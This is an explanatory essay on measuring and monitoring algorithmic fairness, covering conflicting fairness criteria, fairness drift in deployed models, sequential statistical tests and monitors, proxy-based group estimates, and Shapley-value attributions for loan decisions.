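*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination. Suppose every applicant has either a 10 or a 30 per cent risk of default, and a lender that knows each person's risk approves only those at 10 per cent. In one group, 80 of 100 applicants are low-risk, and in the other, 50 of 100. In the first group, 86 people would repay (72 low-risk and 14 high-risk), and the lender approves 84 per cent of them. In the second, 80 would repay (45 low-risk and 35 high-risk), and it approves 56 per cent of them. The lender has judged each person's risk correctly and applied the same rule to everybody, but it still fails equalised odds. To close the gap, it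 would have to treat people with identical risks differently because of their group.

Equal precision means that an approval carries the same risk in either group. In the lender's table, precision is lower in group B, so approved borrowers there default more often. The gaps in precision and approval rate both follow from the difference in repayment rates, so it isn't safe to conclude from the first that the lender is too lenient with group B, or from the second that it is too harsh.

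Calibration by group has a similar appeal. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if the same score means different things in two groups, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat the groups differently. However, a lender can easily satisfy calibration while discriminating. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. If half the residents of a neighbourhood have a 10 per cent risk of default and half have a 50 per cent risk, a bank that ignores income and credit history can give everyone there a score of 0.30. The scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to reject every resident, including the low-risk half.

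Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and hold everyone to one threshold, though they accept that this does not suit every situation. A monitor can't easily verify such a policy, since that would require showing that no better risk estimate was available. The lender will probably track several measures. It should decide in advance which gaps it will act on, because after an alarm the lender can nearly always find some measure that looks fine.

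### Fairness drift over ten years of surgery

A fairness gap that is acceptable at launch may become unacceptable later. In a paper on hospital tools, Davis and colleagues (2022) asked how operators should respond to such fairness drift, and whether some changes in fairness should lead them to pause a tool. The most detailed evidence that this drift occurs comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which used records of 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities.

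The researchers trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The inputs followed those of a risk calculator that surgeons have used for over a decade, and did not include race. They then ran the models on every eligible case from 2014 to 2023 and measured performance each quarter, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. They ran two versions of each model, one left as it was in 2013 and one recalibrated whenever a drift detector found that calibration across all patients had worsened. The detector triggered recalibration twice for the mortality model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

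Some gaps existed from the start, and they showed the same conflict the lender faced. In the 2013 test data, the models were 9 to 13 points more accurate for women than for men, but they missed more of the women who had complications. The share of actual readmissions that the readmission model caught was 14 points lower for women, and the share of pneumonia cases that the pneumonia model caught was 18 points lower. The likely reason is that women had fewer complications. With one threshold for everybody, a model flags fewer women, so it is right about more of the healthy women and misses more of those with complications.

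| Gap | Original model, 2014–2023 | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned almost to its initial size |
| Accuracy by sex, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | No detectable difference |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than without updates in later years |

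The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but the decline was steeper for Black patients. The readmission model also became less accurate overall, yet its gaps by race stayed about the same, so a fall in overall accuracy is not a reliable sign of fairness drift.

In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened while the calibration gap narrowed. Whether a hospital concluded that fairness was improving or getting worse would have depended on which gap it tracked. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women, so neither group received better predictions.

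Davis and colleagues simulated deployment by running old records through models built afterwards, so the predictions could not affect patients' care or outcomes. Real use would add the feedback effects that make accuracy harder to measure. They also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level than usual and describe the work as exploratory. The study provides good evidence that gaps can drift in several directions over a decade, but little evidence of how often they do so in tools that doctors use.

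### What updating a model does to the gaps

Across all patients, the updates in that study worked as intended, stabilising calibration in the mortality and pneumonia models and restoring both calibration and accuracy in the readmission model. Their effect on the gaps between men and women was much less predictable, probably because men made up 91 per cent of cases, so a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflected men. In the pneumonia model, the update improved calibration more for men than for women, which reopened a gap that had been closing.

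The hospital could still have been right to update, because men's predictions improved and women's did not get worse. Whether the gap widens or narrows therefore doesn't by itself show whether an update was good or bad. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, make the same point about true positive rates, where an update can narrow the gap simply by lowering the rate in the group that was doing better. They recommend reporting the change in each group next to the change in the gap.

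They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model and running both versions on the same new cases with known outcomes. Comparing this year's gap with last year's would mix the effect of the update with any change in the applicants. For instance, if the lender updates its model in the month that group B's employer closes, the lender can tell whether the update or the closure changed the approval rates only by running both versions side by side.

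Even a side-by-side comparison can understate the harm from an update. The size of a gap can't be negative, so chance differences between samples nearly always make it look larger than zero. In a calculated example from Ceross and Zhu, the original model has no gap and the update creates one of 5 points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the original model appears on average to have a gap of about 2 points. The estimated harm from the update is therefore about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more consistent but doesn't correct the error.

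### Drift in systems that make real decisions

The assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, values homes to set property tax bills, and each valuation stays in force for three years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied the office's switch to a machine learning model, which it introduced in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. The study measured fairness using the ratio of assessed value to sale price. If cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones, the owners of cheap homes pay more than their share of tax.

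In Chicago the new system roughly halved the disparity. Before the change, a home selling for half the price of another had a ratio about 35 per cent higher, and afterwards about 16 per cent higher. Liu's preferred statistical test gives this result a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification. The model came with richer data and, in 2021 only, a further adjustment meant to prevent this kind of disparity, so the reduction reflects their combined effect.

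In the southern suburbs, the disparity had already shrunk before the new model was introduced. If a home that sells for $100,000 is assessed at $130,000, and its price then rises to $130,000, the error disappears without any change to the valuation. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The figure corresponding to Chicago's 35 per cent fell from 38 to 30 per cent while the 2017 valuations were still in force. In 2023, prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest. The new model, trained on sales from the boom, valued those homes too highly, and the reassessment had no detectable effect on the disparity.

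An auditor who looked only at Chicago would therefore have praised the model, while one who looked only at the southern suburbs would have found no benefit. Liu argues that fairness audits should be timed to market movements rather than a fixed schedule. The lender could similarly check its fairness figures whenever unemployment rises faster in one group than in the other.

The people who use a model can also change their behaviour over time. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a commercial search platform to find candidates, and its staff then draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, with no documented retraining of the software or deliberate intervention.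 The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18 to 9 per cent. Halving both groups' rates would by itself shrink the gap to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed. Galdón-Clavell could not determine what, because the agency kept no record of its staff's searches and the vendor did not disclose how its platform matches candidates.

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for predicting which welfare applications needed investigating shows how quickly a correction can fail. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city's first model flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of Dutch ones. Among people who had done nothing wrong, it flagged 44 per cent of the non-Dutch and 26 per cent of the Dutch. But 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing wrong, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it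 flagged. The city chose a different measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then reweighted its training data to reduce the disparity by nationality. This largely worked on test data, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The threshold was part of the problem because it was too low and raised false alarms overall, but that does not explain why the bias changed direction. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

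## Small samples, repeated tests and missing group data

Fairness figures move partly by chance. Before the large employer closed, the lender approved 68 per cent of group A and 56 per cent of group B, a gap of 12 points. Suppose those are its long-run rates. Each week it sees only about 2,250 applicants from group A and 250 from group B. If one week's group B includes ten more applicants than usual who qualify for approval, the gap shrinks to 8 points, although nothing about the lender has changed.

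### How uncertain one week's gap is

The standard error measures how far a figure typically strays from its long-run value. For a gap between two approval rates, it is

√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 2,250 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 250) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here 6.4 points, on either side of the estimate. A lender that measures a gap of 12 points in one week can therefore say only that its long-run gap is probably between 5.6 and 18.4 points.

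Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from group B. If twice as many people from group A applied, the interval would narrow only from 6.4 points to 6.3. The four-fifths ratio is just as unstable. The lender's long-run ratio is 0.82, which passes, but the weekly ratio will fall below 0.8 in about three weeks out of ten.

Error rates are even harder to estimate precisely, because each one uses only part of the group. The false positive rate covers only applicants who would default, about 100 of the week's 250 from group B, so the interval for the gap in false positive rates extends nearly 9 points either way, even if the lender knew every outcome.

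With samples this small, a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of fairness. A single weekly test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 9 points in the approval gap, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller change. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing procedure on synthetic patient data covering 16 diseases, dividing the patients into groups in 15 ways. Divisions with larger gaps tended to produce significant results more often, but the correlation was only moderate (0.56). It rose to 0.78 when they measured each gap relative to the smallest gap detectable in its sample.

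The 12-point gap is an exact record of that week's decisions, and the people turned away went without loans whether or not the gap was a fluke. The interval concerns the lender's long-run behaviour, so the lender needs it to decide whether to expect the same gap next week. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate this distinction with coin tosses, where anyone can count the heads so far but has to estimate the coin's bias.

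### Fifty-two tests a year

Suppose the lender takes 12 points as its baseline and raises an alarm whenever the weekly gap is more than 6.4 points away from it. If nothing changes, each week has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Over 52 independent weeks, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

The lender should expect two or three false alarms a year from this one measure, and more if it tracks several measures or groups.

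It could set a stricter limit by dividing the 5 per cent by 52, a method called the Bonferroni correction. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5 per cent, but raises the limit from 6.4 points to 10.9. When the employer closes and the gap widens to 18 points, the chance of detecting the change each week is 45 per cent with the original limit but only 7 per cent with the stricter one.

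A longer window helps more. Monthly figures have an interval of 3.2 points, and a monthly test has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the closure once a full month of data reflects it. But if the employer closes halfway through a month, that month's gap averages only 15 points and the chance of detection drops to about 45 per cent, so the alarm may not come for another month. Over a year, the twelve monthly tests still have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

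### Adding up small departures

A weekly test forgets last week. Five gaps of 17 or 18 points in a row are strong evidence of a change, but none of them crosses the 18.4-point mark. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of such departures. It dates from 1954, and *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adapts it to deployed models. For the lender the rule is

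new total = previous total + this week's gap − 12 − 3, or zero if that is negative

The 12 is the baseline gap, and the 3 is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from pushing up the total. *Towards Fair ML* (Kruyt, 2023) sets the allowance at half the shift worth detecting, which here is the 6-point widening caused by the closure. If the gaps in the five weeks after the closure are 17, 18, 17, 18 and 18, the running total is 2, 5, 7, 10 and then 13. With an alarm limit of 11, the chart raises an alarm in the fifth week. A second total can detect a narrowing gap in the same way.

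The approximate averages below assume that weekly gaps vary around their true value in a bell curve.

| Rule applied each week | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the gap is more than 6.4 points from 12 | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Alarm if the gap is more than 10.9 points from 12 | 20 years | 14 weeks |
| Two running totals with a limit of 11 | 20 years | 4 weeks |

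Kruyt compared five monitoring methods on simulated data from a bank's fraud model, in which the false positive rate for older customers rose from 5 per cent to as much as 12.5 per cent. The cumulative-sum chart was among the three most effective. The simulation assumed that half of all applicants were fraudsters, which would give a monitor far more fraud cases than a real bank has.

A cumulative-sum chart does less well with brief changes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) ran one on 21 models whose outputs researchers had adjusted to shrink a fairness gap, then simulated a shift that reopened it. Nine models set off an alarm almost at once because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 10 points. Five more set one off seven or eight steps into the shift, and the other seven never did. In one of those seven, the gap grew from 1 point to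 about 13, but the excess did not last long enough to add up to an alarm. These proportions depend on the size of each simulated shift, so they do not show how often a chart would miss a real one.

The settings also matter a great deal. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes them as a balance between false alarms and delay. That balance is hard to find from past data. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic tests, one alarm limit produced 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. These errors depended much more on which random sample of patients a run had drawn than on the disease. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one group of patients does not carry over to another.

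An error in the baseline can do this kind of damage. Suppose the lender estimates its baseline from a single month and gets 9 points instead of 12, which is within that month's margin of error. An ordinary week's gap then equals the baseline plus the allowance, so the total no longer tends to fall back to zero. The chart will raise a false alarm about every 20 weeks instead of every 20 years. The lender's time would be better spent basing the estimate on several months of data than fine-tuning the limit.

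### A test that stays valid however often one looks

Even a well-tuned cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm. An auditor who plans to accuse a lender of discrimination may want the chance of ever raising one to be at most 5 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) provides a test with this guarantee.

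They imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the lender treats the two groups differently. Applicants arrive in pairs, one from each group. Write 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. After each pair,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B))

The number λ is the size of the bet, which the sceptic must choose before seeing the pair. If λ = 0.25, the sceptic's wealth grows by 25 per cent when the lender approves the applicant from A and denies the one from B. It shrinks by 25 per cent in the opposite case and stays the same when both applicants get the same decision.

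If the approval rates are equal, the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, and the sceptic's expected wealth stays at $1 whatever bets they place. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20, because if more than one in 20 such sceptics reached $20 and stopped there, their average wealth would exceed $1. Ville's inequality is the general version of this result. Under the alarm rule it gives, the auditor rejects equal treatment once wealth reaches $1 ÷ 0.05, or $20. The auditor can check after every pair because the inequality covers all times at once.

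If the rates differ, a good choice of λ makes the wealth grow exponentially. With approval rates of 68 and 56 per cent and λ = 0.25, it grows by about 1.5 per cent per pair on average and reaches $20 after roughly 200 pairs, less than a week of group B's applications. An auditor does not know the best λ in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and adjust it after each pair using only past decisions, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative value is a bet that the lender favours group B. Because λ has to be learned, reaching $20 takes somewhat longer. When one group is larger, the auditor can average its decisions, comparing each applicant from B with the nine from A who arrived alongside. With ideal bets, that would reduce the number of group B applicants needed from about 200 to about 110.

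The number of pairs needed depends mainly on the size of the gap. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number is at most on the order of

(1 ÷ gap²) × log(1 ÷ (gap² × false alarm rate))

Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the wait, while a stricter false alarm rate costs comparatively little.

The lender already knows that its approval rates differ, so it would learn nothing from a test of exact equality. Chugg and colleagues also give a version that allows a tolerance. The sceptic splits the money between two bets, one that the gap exceeds the tolerance in favour of A and one that it does so in favour of B. Because there are two chances of a false alarm, a bet must multiply its stake by 40 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. With a tolerance of 12 points, the sceptic would need at least 970 pairs, or nearly four weeks, to detect the closure, even with the best λ from the start.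 The guarantee still holds if the applicants or the model change, as long as the gap stays within the tolerance. But the test may miss a gap that opens and then closes again.

Chugg and colleagues compared the original betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating the conventional tests without correction was occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50 per cent. They also tried a correction that halves the permitted false alarm rate with each new batch, so the rates never add up to more than 5 per cent. By the tenth batch, the permitted rate is about 0.005 per cent, which makes a real gap very hard to detect. The betting test was almost always faster than either approach at a given false alarm rate.

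They did not compare betting with a cumulative-sum chart. The chart seems the better choice for the lender's own staff, because they can investigate a false alarm with little effort and carry on monitoring. A betting test ends when it raises an alarm, and starting another brings a new 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

An operator that watches many groups or branches can place a separate bet on each. With ten bets, the usual correction requires one of them to reach 200 instead of 20. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, point out that this rule uses only the largest fortune. Multiplying the fortunes uses all the evidence. If each of the ten bets has grown to only 1.35, their product is just over 20 and the test rejects. If the problem affects a single branch, however, losses on the other nine reduce the product, and averaging the fortunes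 works better. Bharti and colleagues combine the two rules into a test that does well in both situations. An alarm from this test indicates a problem in at least one branch, and staff then have to find out which. Multiplication also requires the streams to be independent, so it would suit separate branches better than ten comparisons that all involve the same group A applicants.

### An interval after every decision

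The lender cannot tell from an alarm how large the gap is. Computer scientists have addressed this with runtime verification, which checks a program against a formal requirement while it runs. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that output a new interval for the gap after each event.

The lender and its applicants are modeled as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. From the start state, the system moves to "applicant from A" or "applicant from B", then to "approved" or "denied", and back to the start. The monitor receives the sequence of states, such as "applicant from A", "approved", "applicant from B", "denied", but not the probabilities.

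Each visit to "applicant from A" is like a toss of one coin, with approval as heads, and each visit to "applicant from B" is like a toss of another. The monitor pairs the tosses, subtracts one result from the other and averages the differences. It then adds a margin on each side of the average that shrinks as pairs accumulate. In the lending experiment, an update took 13 microseconds.

The size of the margin depends on which guarantee the lender wants. With a pointwise guarantee, the interval on any given date has at least a 95 per cent probability of containing the true gap. With a uniform guarantee, there is a 95 per cent probability that every interval the monitor ever outputs contains it. Cano and colleagues note that a monitor with only the pointwise guarantee will almost surely be wrong at least once if it runs forever. The 52 weekly tests have the same problem. The pointwise guarantee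 is enough for a lender that publishes one figure on a date fixed in advance, but a lender whose staff look every day and act when the interval seems alarming needs the uniform one.

The next table gives the margins for the lender, in percentage points either way. The last two columns use the formulas of Henzinger and colleagues.

| Applicants from group B so far | Ordinary interval | Pointwise | Uniform |
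|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (one week) | 6.4 | 17 | 37 |
| 1,000 (one month) | 3.2 | 8.6 | 19 |
| 12,000 (one year) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The ordinary interval is narrower partly because it uses every applicant from group A and the observed approval rates. It is also an approximation that works only for reasonably large samples, while the other two hold for any sample size and any approval rates. With a measured gap of 12 points, the uniform interval would need about ten weeks of data to rule out a zero gap. A betting test can do that much sooner, but the interval also shows how large the gap could be.

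Sometimes the monitor cannot observe the whole state, for instance because the next event may depend on information the lender does not disclose. Henzinger and colleagues have a second kind of monitor for this, but it needs an upper bound on how long the system's starting state continues to affect its behavior. In their lending example, which had 171 hidden states, the only bound they had was very loose. Narrowing the margin of error on the gap in approval rates to 10 points would have taken about a trillion observations, or millions of years at the lender's pace. They attribute this to the loose bound and to the way errors grow when the monitor divides one estimate by another, and they expect improvements in both to help.

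Both monitors also assume that the probabilities stay fixed, which seriously limits their ability to detect drift. When the employer closes, group B's approval rate changes, and an average over the whole year will mix the old rate with the new one. Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can predict the long-run gap if the system can change arbitrarily. A lender that has denied everyone in group B so far could start approving all of them tomorrow, and no record of past decisions would rule that out. Every monitor therefore has to assume something about how the system can change.

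### When nobody recorded the group

All these methods require the lender to know who belongs to group B. Often it does not, and a common substitute is to estimate each person's race from their surname and address. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines why assessments based on such proxies tend to exaggerate disparities.

For example, suppose the lender serves two districts. North has 1,000 applicants, 800 of them from group B. South has 9,000, of whom 200 are from group B. The lender approves half of the applicants in North and 70 per cent in South, whatever their group. Its true approval rates are then 69.6 per cent for group A and 54 per cent for group B, a gap of 15.6 points.

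An analyst who knows only the addresses might apply a threshold and count anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of belonging to B as a member of B. Everyone in North then counts as B and everyone in South as A, and the measured gap is 20 points. The threshold counts 200 members of B in South, where the approval rate is high, as A, and 200 members of A in North, where it is low, as B.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping the probabilities instead. Each applicant from North counts as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 of a person in group A, so that

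approval rate for B = sum of P(B) over approved applicants ÷ sum of P(B) over all applicants

The weighted method gives exactly the right answer in this example because approval is unrelated to group within each district. Chen and colleagues show that the bias of the weighted estimate comes entirely from any association between group and outcome among people with the same proxy values.

Now suppose the lender discriminates openly, approving 70 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B in both districts.

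| | True gap | Threshold | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on district | 15.6 | 20.0 | 15.6 |
| Approval depends only on group | 20.0 | 15.6 | 12.1 |

Both methods now understate the gap, the weighted one by more. A proxy based on address reveals differences between districts well but blurs differences in how the lender treats neighbours. A lender that relies on proxies could therefore miss much of the most blatant kind of discrimination.

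One option is to report the range of gaps consistent with the data. The lender described earlier approves half of applicants in North and 70 per cent in South. In North, 500 people got loans and only 200 applicants belong to group A, so between 300 and 500 of the loans went to group B. In South, anywhere from none to all of the 200 applicants from group B may have succeeded. Group B's overall approval rate is therefore between 30 and 70 per cent, and the gap is anywhere from 42 points in favour of A to 2 points in favour of B.

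That range is too wide to be of much use. More applicants would not narrow it, because the group data would still be missing, but a better proxy would. If 950 of the applicants in North and 50 in South belonged to group B, the same approval figures would put the gap between 14 and 26 points, which is enough to show that group B does worse. Even these limits assume that the lender knows what share of its applicants in each district belongs to group B. A census gives the share among residents, which may differ from the share among applicants.

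The lender could also ask applicants which group they belong to. If it asks a random 1,000 each month and they all answer truthfully, about 100 will be from group B. The interval for the gap is then about 10 points either way after a month and 3 points after a year. Proxies can help the lender decide whom to ask. If it drew half of this sample from applicants in North and weighted the answers to correct for this, it could reduce the monthly margin to about 8 points without guessing anyone's group.

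Some people will refuse to answer, and if the lender asks after its decision, the result can affect who replies. If 80 per cent of successful applicants reply but only half of the unsuccessful ones do, Group B's approval rate of 56 per cent will appear to be 67 per cent. Asking before the decision prevents this, though people who expect a denial may still be more reluctant to answer.

Applicants may object on privacy grounds to a lender recording their race, and they may reasonably fear that the record will influence the decision or leak. In some kinds of lending, the law also limits what a lender may ask. One reply is that the lender can discriminate without this record, since an address may reveal much the same information to the model, and that the lack of a record makes the discrimination harder to detect. Inferring race from a proxy is also not clearly more respectful of privacy, because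 it assigns people a race without asking them. These replies are weaker if loan officers can see the answers, so the lender could have an outside body collect them and return only the totals for each group.

Applicants who distrust even that body could use randomised response, an old survey technique. Each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they give their true group, and on tails they toss again and report one group for heads and the other for tails. Nobody can tell from a single reply which group the person belongs to, but the lender knows that about half the replies are random and can correct the totals. This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If all 10,000 applicants in a month answered this way, the margin on the approval gap would be about 9.6 points, compared with 3.2 if they all answered directly.

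## How a decision is attributed to its inputs

A fairness figure describes thousands of decisions at once, but a denied applicant wants the reasons for one. Take the applicant who scored 0.27. Suppose that a typical approved borrower scores 0.10 and that the two differ only in debt and credit history. An attribution divides the gap of 0.17 between those two inputs. To compute one, the lender runs its model on every combination:

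| Debt | Credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.10 |
| Applicant's | Typical | 0.15 |
| Typical | Applicant's | 0.26 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.27 |

The applicant's debt adds 0.05 to the score of someone with a typical credit history, but only 0.01 to the score of someone with the applicant's short history. The amount of the gap attributed to debt therefore depends on whether the lender switches debt or credit history first.

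### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, which was to average each member's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. For a model with d inputs, let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

(1 ÷ d!) × sum over all orders of [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)]

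Two inputs have only two orders:

| Order | Debt adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Credit history first | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The averages add up to 0.17, and credit history accounts for most of it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the four properties that together single out this method. The attributions add up to the whole gap, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes v gets zero, and the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate attributions. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the family of methods commonly used to compute Shapley values for models. Shapley's proof takes v as given, but a model has no output for an application with blank fields, so somebody has to decide what to put in them.

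### What it means for an input to be absent

One option is to fill each blank with values drawn from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. Call this independent replacement. The other is conditioning, which draws only from cases that match the known inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on a tiny model that outputs input 1 and ignores input 2. Both inputs are 0 or 1, they are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. For the case in which both are 1, the calculation runs as follows:

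| Known inputs | Average output, independent replacement | Average output, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to input 1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution to input 2** | **0** | **0.25** |

The two methods differ only when input 2 alone is known. Under conditioning, if input 2 is known to be 1, then input 1 must also be 1. Input 2 then adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 0.25.

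Now suppose that input 1 is part-time work, input 2 is sex, and an output of 1 means a denial. Every woman who applies works part-time and no man does. Independent replacement gives sex no credit for a woman's denial, while conditioning gives it half the credit.

The case for independent replacement is that it describes what the model does. Changing the recorded sex on the form would not change the output. Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output regardless of how they are related in the outside world, so the right test is to set one input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. Conditioning also has a serious drawback for an auditor, because it could not reveal that the lender had started to use sex directly. If the lender switched to a model that used sex and ignored part-time work, conditioning would still give each input 0.25.

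The argument for conditioning is that this model denies every woman and approves every man, so an attribution of zero for sex could make the model look harmless. Independent replacement also requires running the model on a woman who works full-time. The training data included no such person, so the model's output for her may be meaningless.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For explaining loan denials they favour independent replacement, which they call true to the model. They fitted a linear model to data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and reset them to the average one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the rankings from independent replacement than with those from conditioning. This was bound to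 happen, because independent replacement in a linear model attributes to each input its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what resetting the input removes. The test still shows that conditioning can be a poor guide for an applicant who wants to change the model's output.

Chen and colleagues prefer conditioning, or being true to the data, when the aim is to learn about the world or to find proxies. They trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index as an input, and conditioning still gave the index credit because it was correlated with inputs the model did use. A lender could look for hidden reliance on sex in the same way, though Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. A lender can also compute both versions, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does in a check for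 equal treatment on US census data.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another method, which uses knowledge of how the inputs affect each other. If being a woman leads people to work part-time, sex gets 0.25 in the example. A variant the paper also discusses, which always adds causes before their effects, would give sex the full 0.5 in that case. If sex and part-time work merely share a common cause, sex gets zero. These values depend on a causal account that the lender would have to defend.

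### Compared with whom

An attribution also depends on its reference, which is the case or population it compares the applicant with. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, illustrate this with a removal company. Nine in ten applicants are men, and half of all applicants are good lifters, all of them men. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who are good lifters. Both models recommend a man who is a good lifter with a score of 1, and the table shows the attributions for his score under each model.

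| How absent inputs are filled | Every man: sex | Every man: lifting | Men who lift: sex | Men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the known inputs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Independently, from all applicants | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Independently, all combinations equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model that recommends every man depends entirely on sex. Yet when the reference is all applicants, sex receives an attribution of only 0.10 for a man, because his score is 1 and the average is already 0.9. For a woman, the attribution is −0.9. An auditor who looked only at successful applicants could therefore miss how much the model relies on sex.

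A lender's choice of reference can also change the main reason on a notice. Suppose the lender compares the denied applicant with approved borrowers who score 0.16 and have equally short credit histories but almost no debt. Credit history then gets an attribution of zero, and debt gets the whole gap of 0.11. Both attributions are correct. The one based on a typical approved borrower explains why this applicant did worse than most approved applicants, while the one based on newer borrowers is more useful to someone who can pay off debt but can't quickly build a ten-year credit history.

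Software examples often use a convenient reference instead. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production*, a guide to a monitoring service that Amazon closed to new customers in July 2026, uses a single row of column averages from the test data. If a column records home ownership as 0 or 1 and 60 per cent of people own their homes, the lender would be comparing each applicant with a reference value of 0.6, which no real applicant can have.

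### Sampling and the shortcut for trees

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of known inputs. Four inputs have 16 such sets, but 20 inputs have about a million. With 20 inputs, explaining 10,000 applications a month would take more than 10 billion runs of the model, even with a single reference case.

KernelSHAP, the usual shortcut that works for any type of model, runs the model on only a sample of the sets of known inputs (100 in the AWS example). It then fits a formula that predicts the output by adding one number for each known input. The fit gives the most weight to sets with very few or nearly all inputs known, and it forces the numbers to add up to the whole gap between the model's output and the baseline output. If every set were included, these numbers would equal the Shapley values exactly.

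Sampling adds random error, so two runs on the same application can give different attributions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the calculation 250 times for one income prediction and found that nearly all the error was random variation rather than bias. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

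That error can change the reasons an applicant receives. Suppose the true attributions to two inputs are 0.07 and 0.06, and the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 0.02 from sampling. About three runs in ten will rank the two inputs in the wrong order. Sixteen times as many samples would reduce this to about one run in 44.

Covert and Lee add an error estimate and guidance on how many samples to use, both of which the original KernelSHAP lacked. They also recommend sampling sets in pairs, so that a run with only debt and income known is paired with a run where everything except those two is known. This usually gives a more precise answer for the same number of runs.

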